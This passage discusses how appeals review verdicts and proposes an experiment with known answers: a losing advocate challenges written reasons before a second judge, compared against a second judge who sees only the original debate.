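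Appeals provide that review, but a reversal doesn't prove that the first verdict was wrong, since the appeal judges may be mistaken or divided, as in all 15 of these cases. An experiment with known answers could test the value of review directly by letting the losing advocate challenge the written reasons before a second judge. It would also need a comparison in which the second judge sees the original debate without the reasons, to separate the value of reviewing a decision from that of a second opinion.
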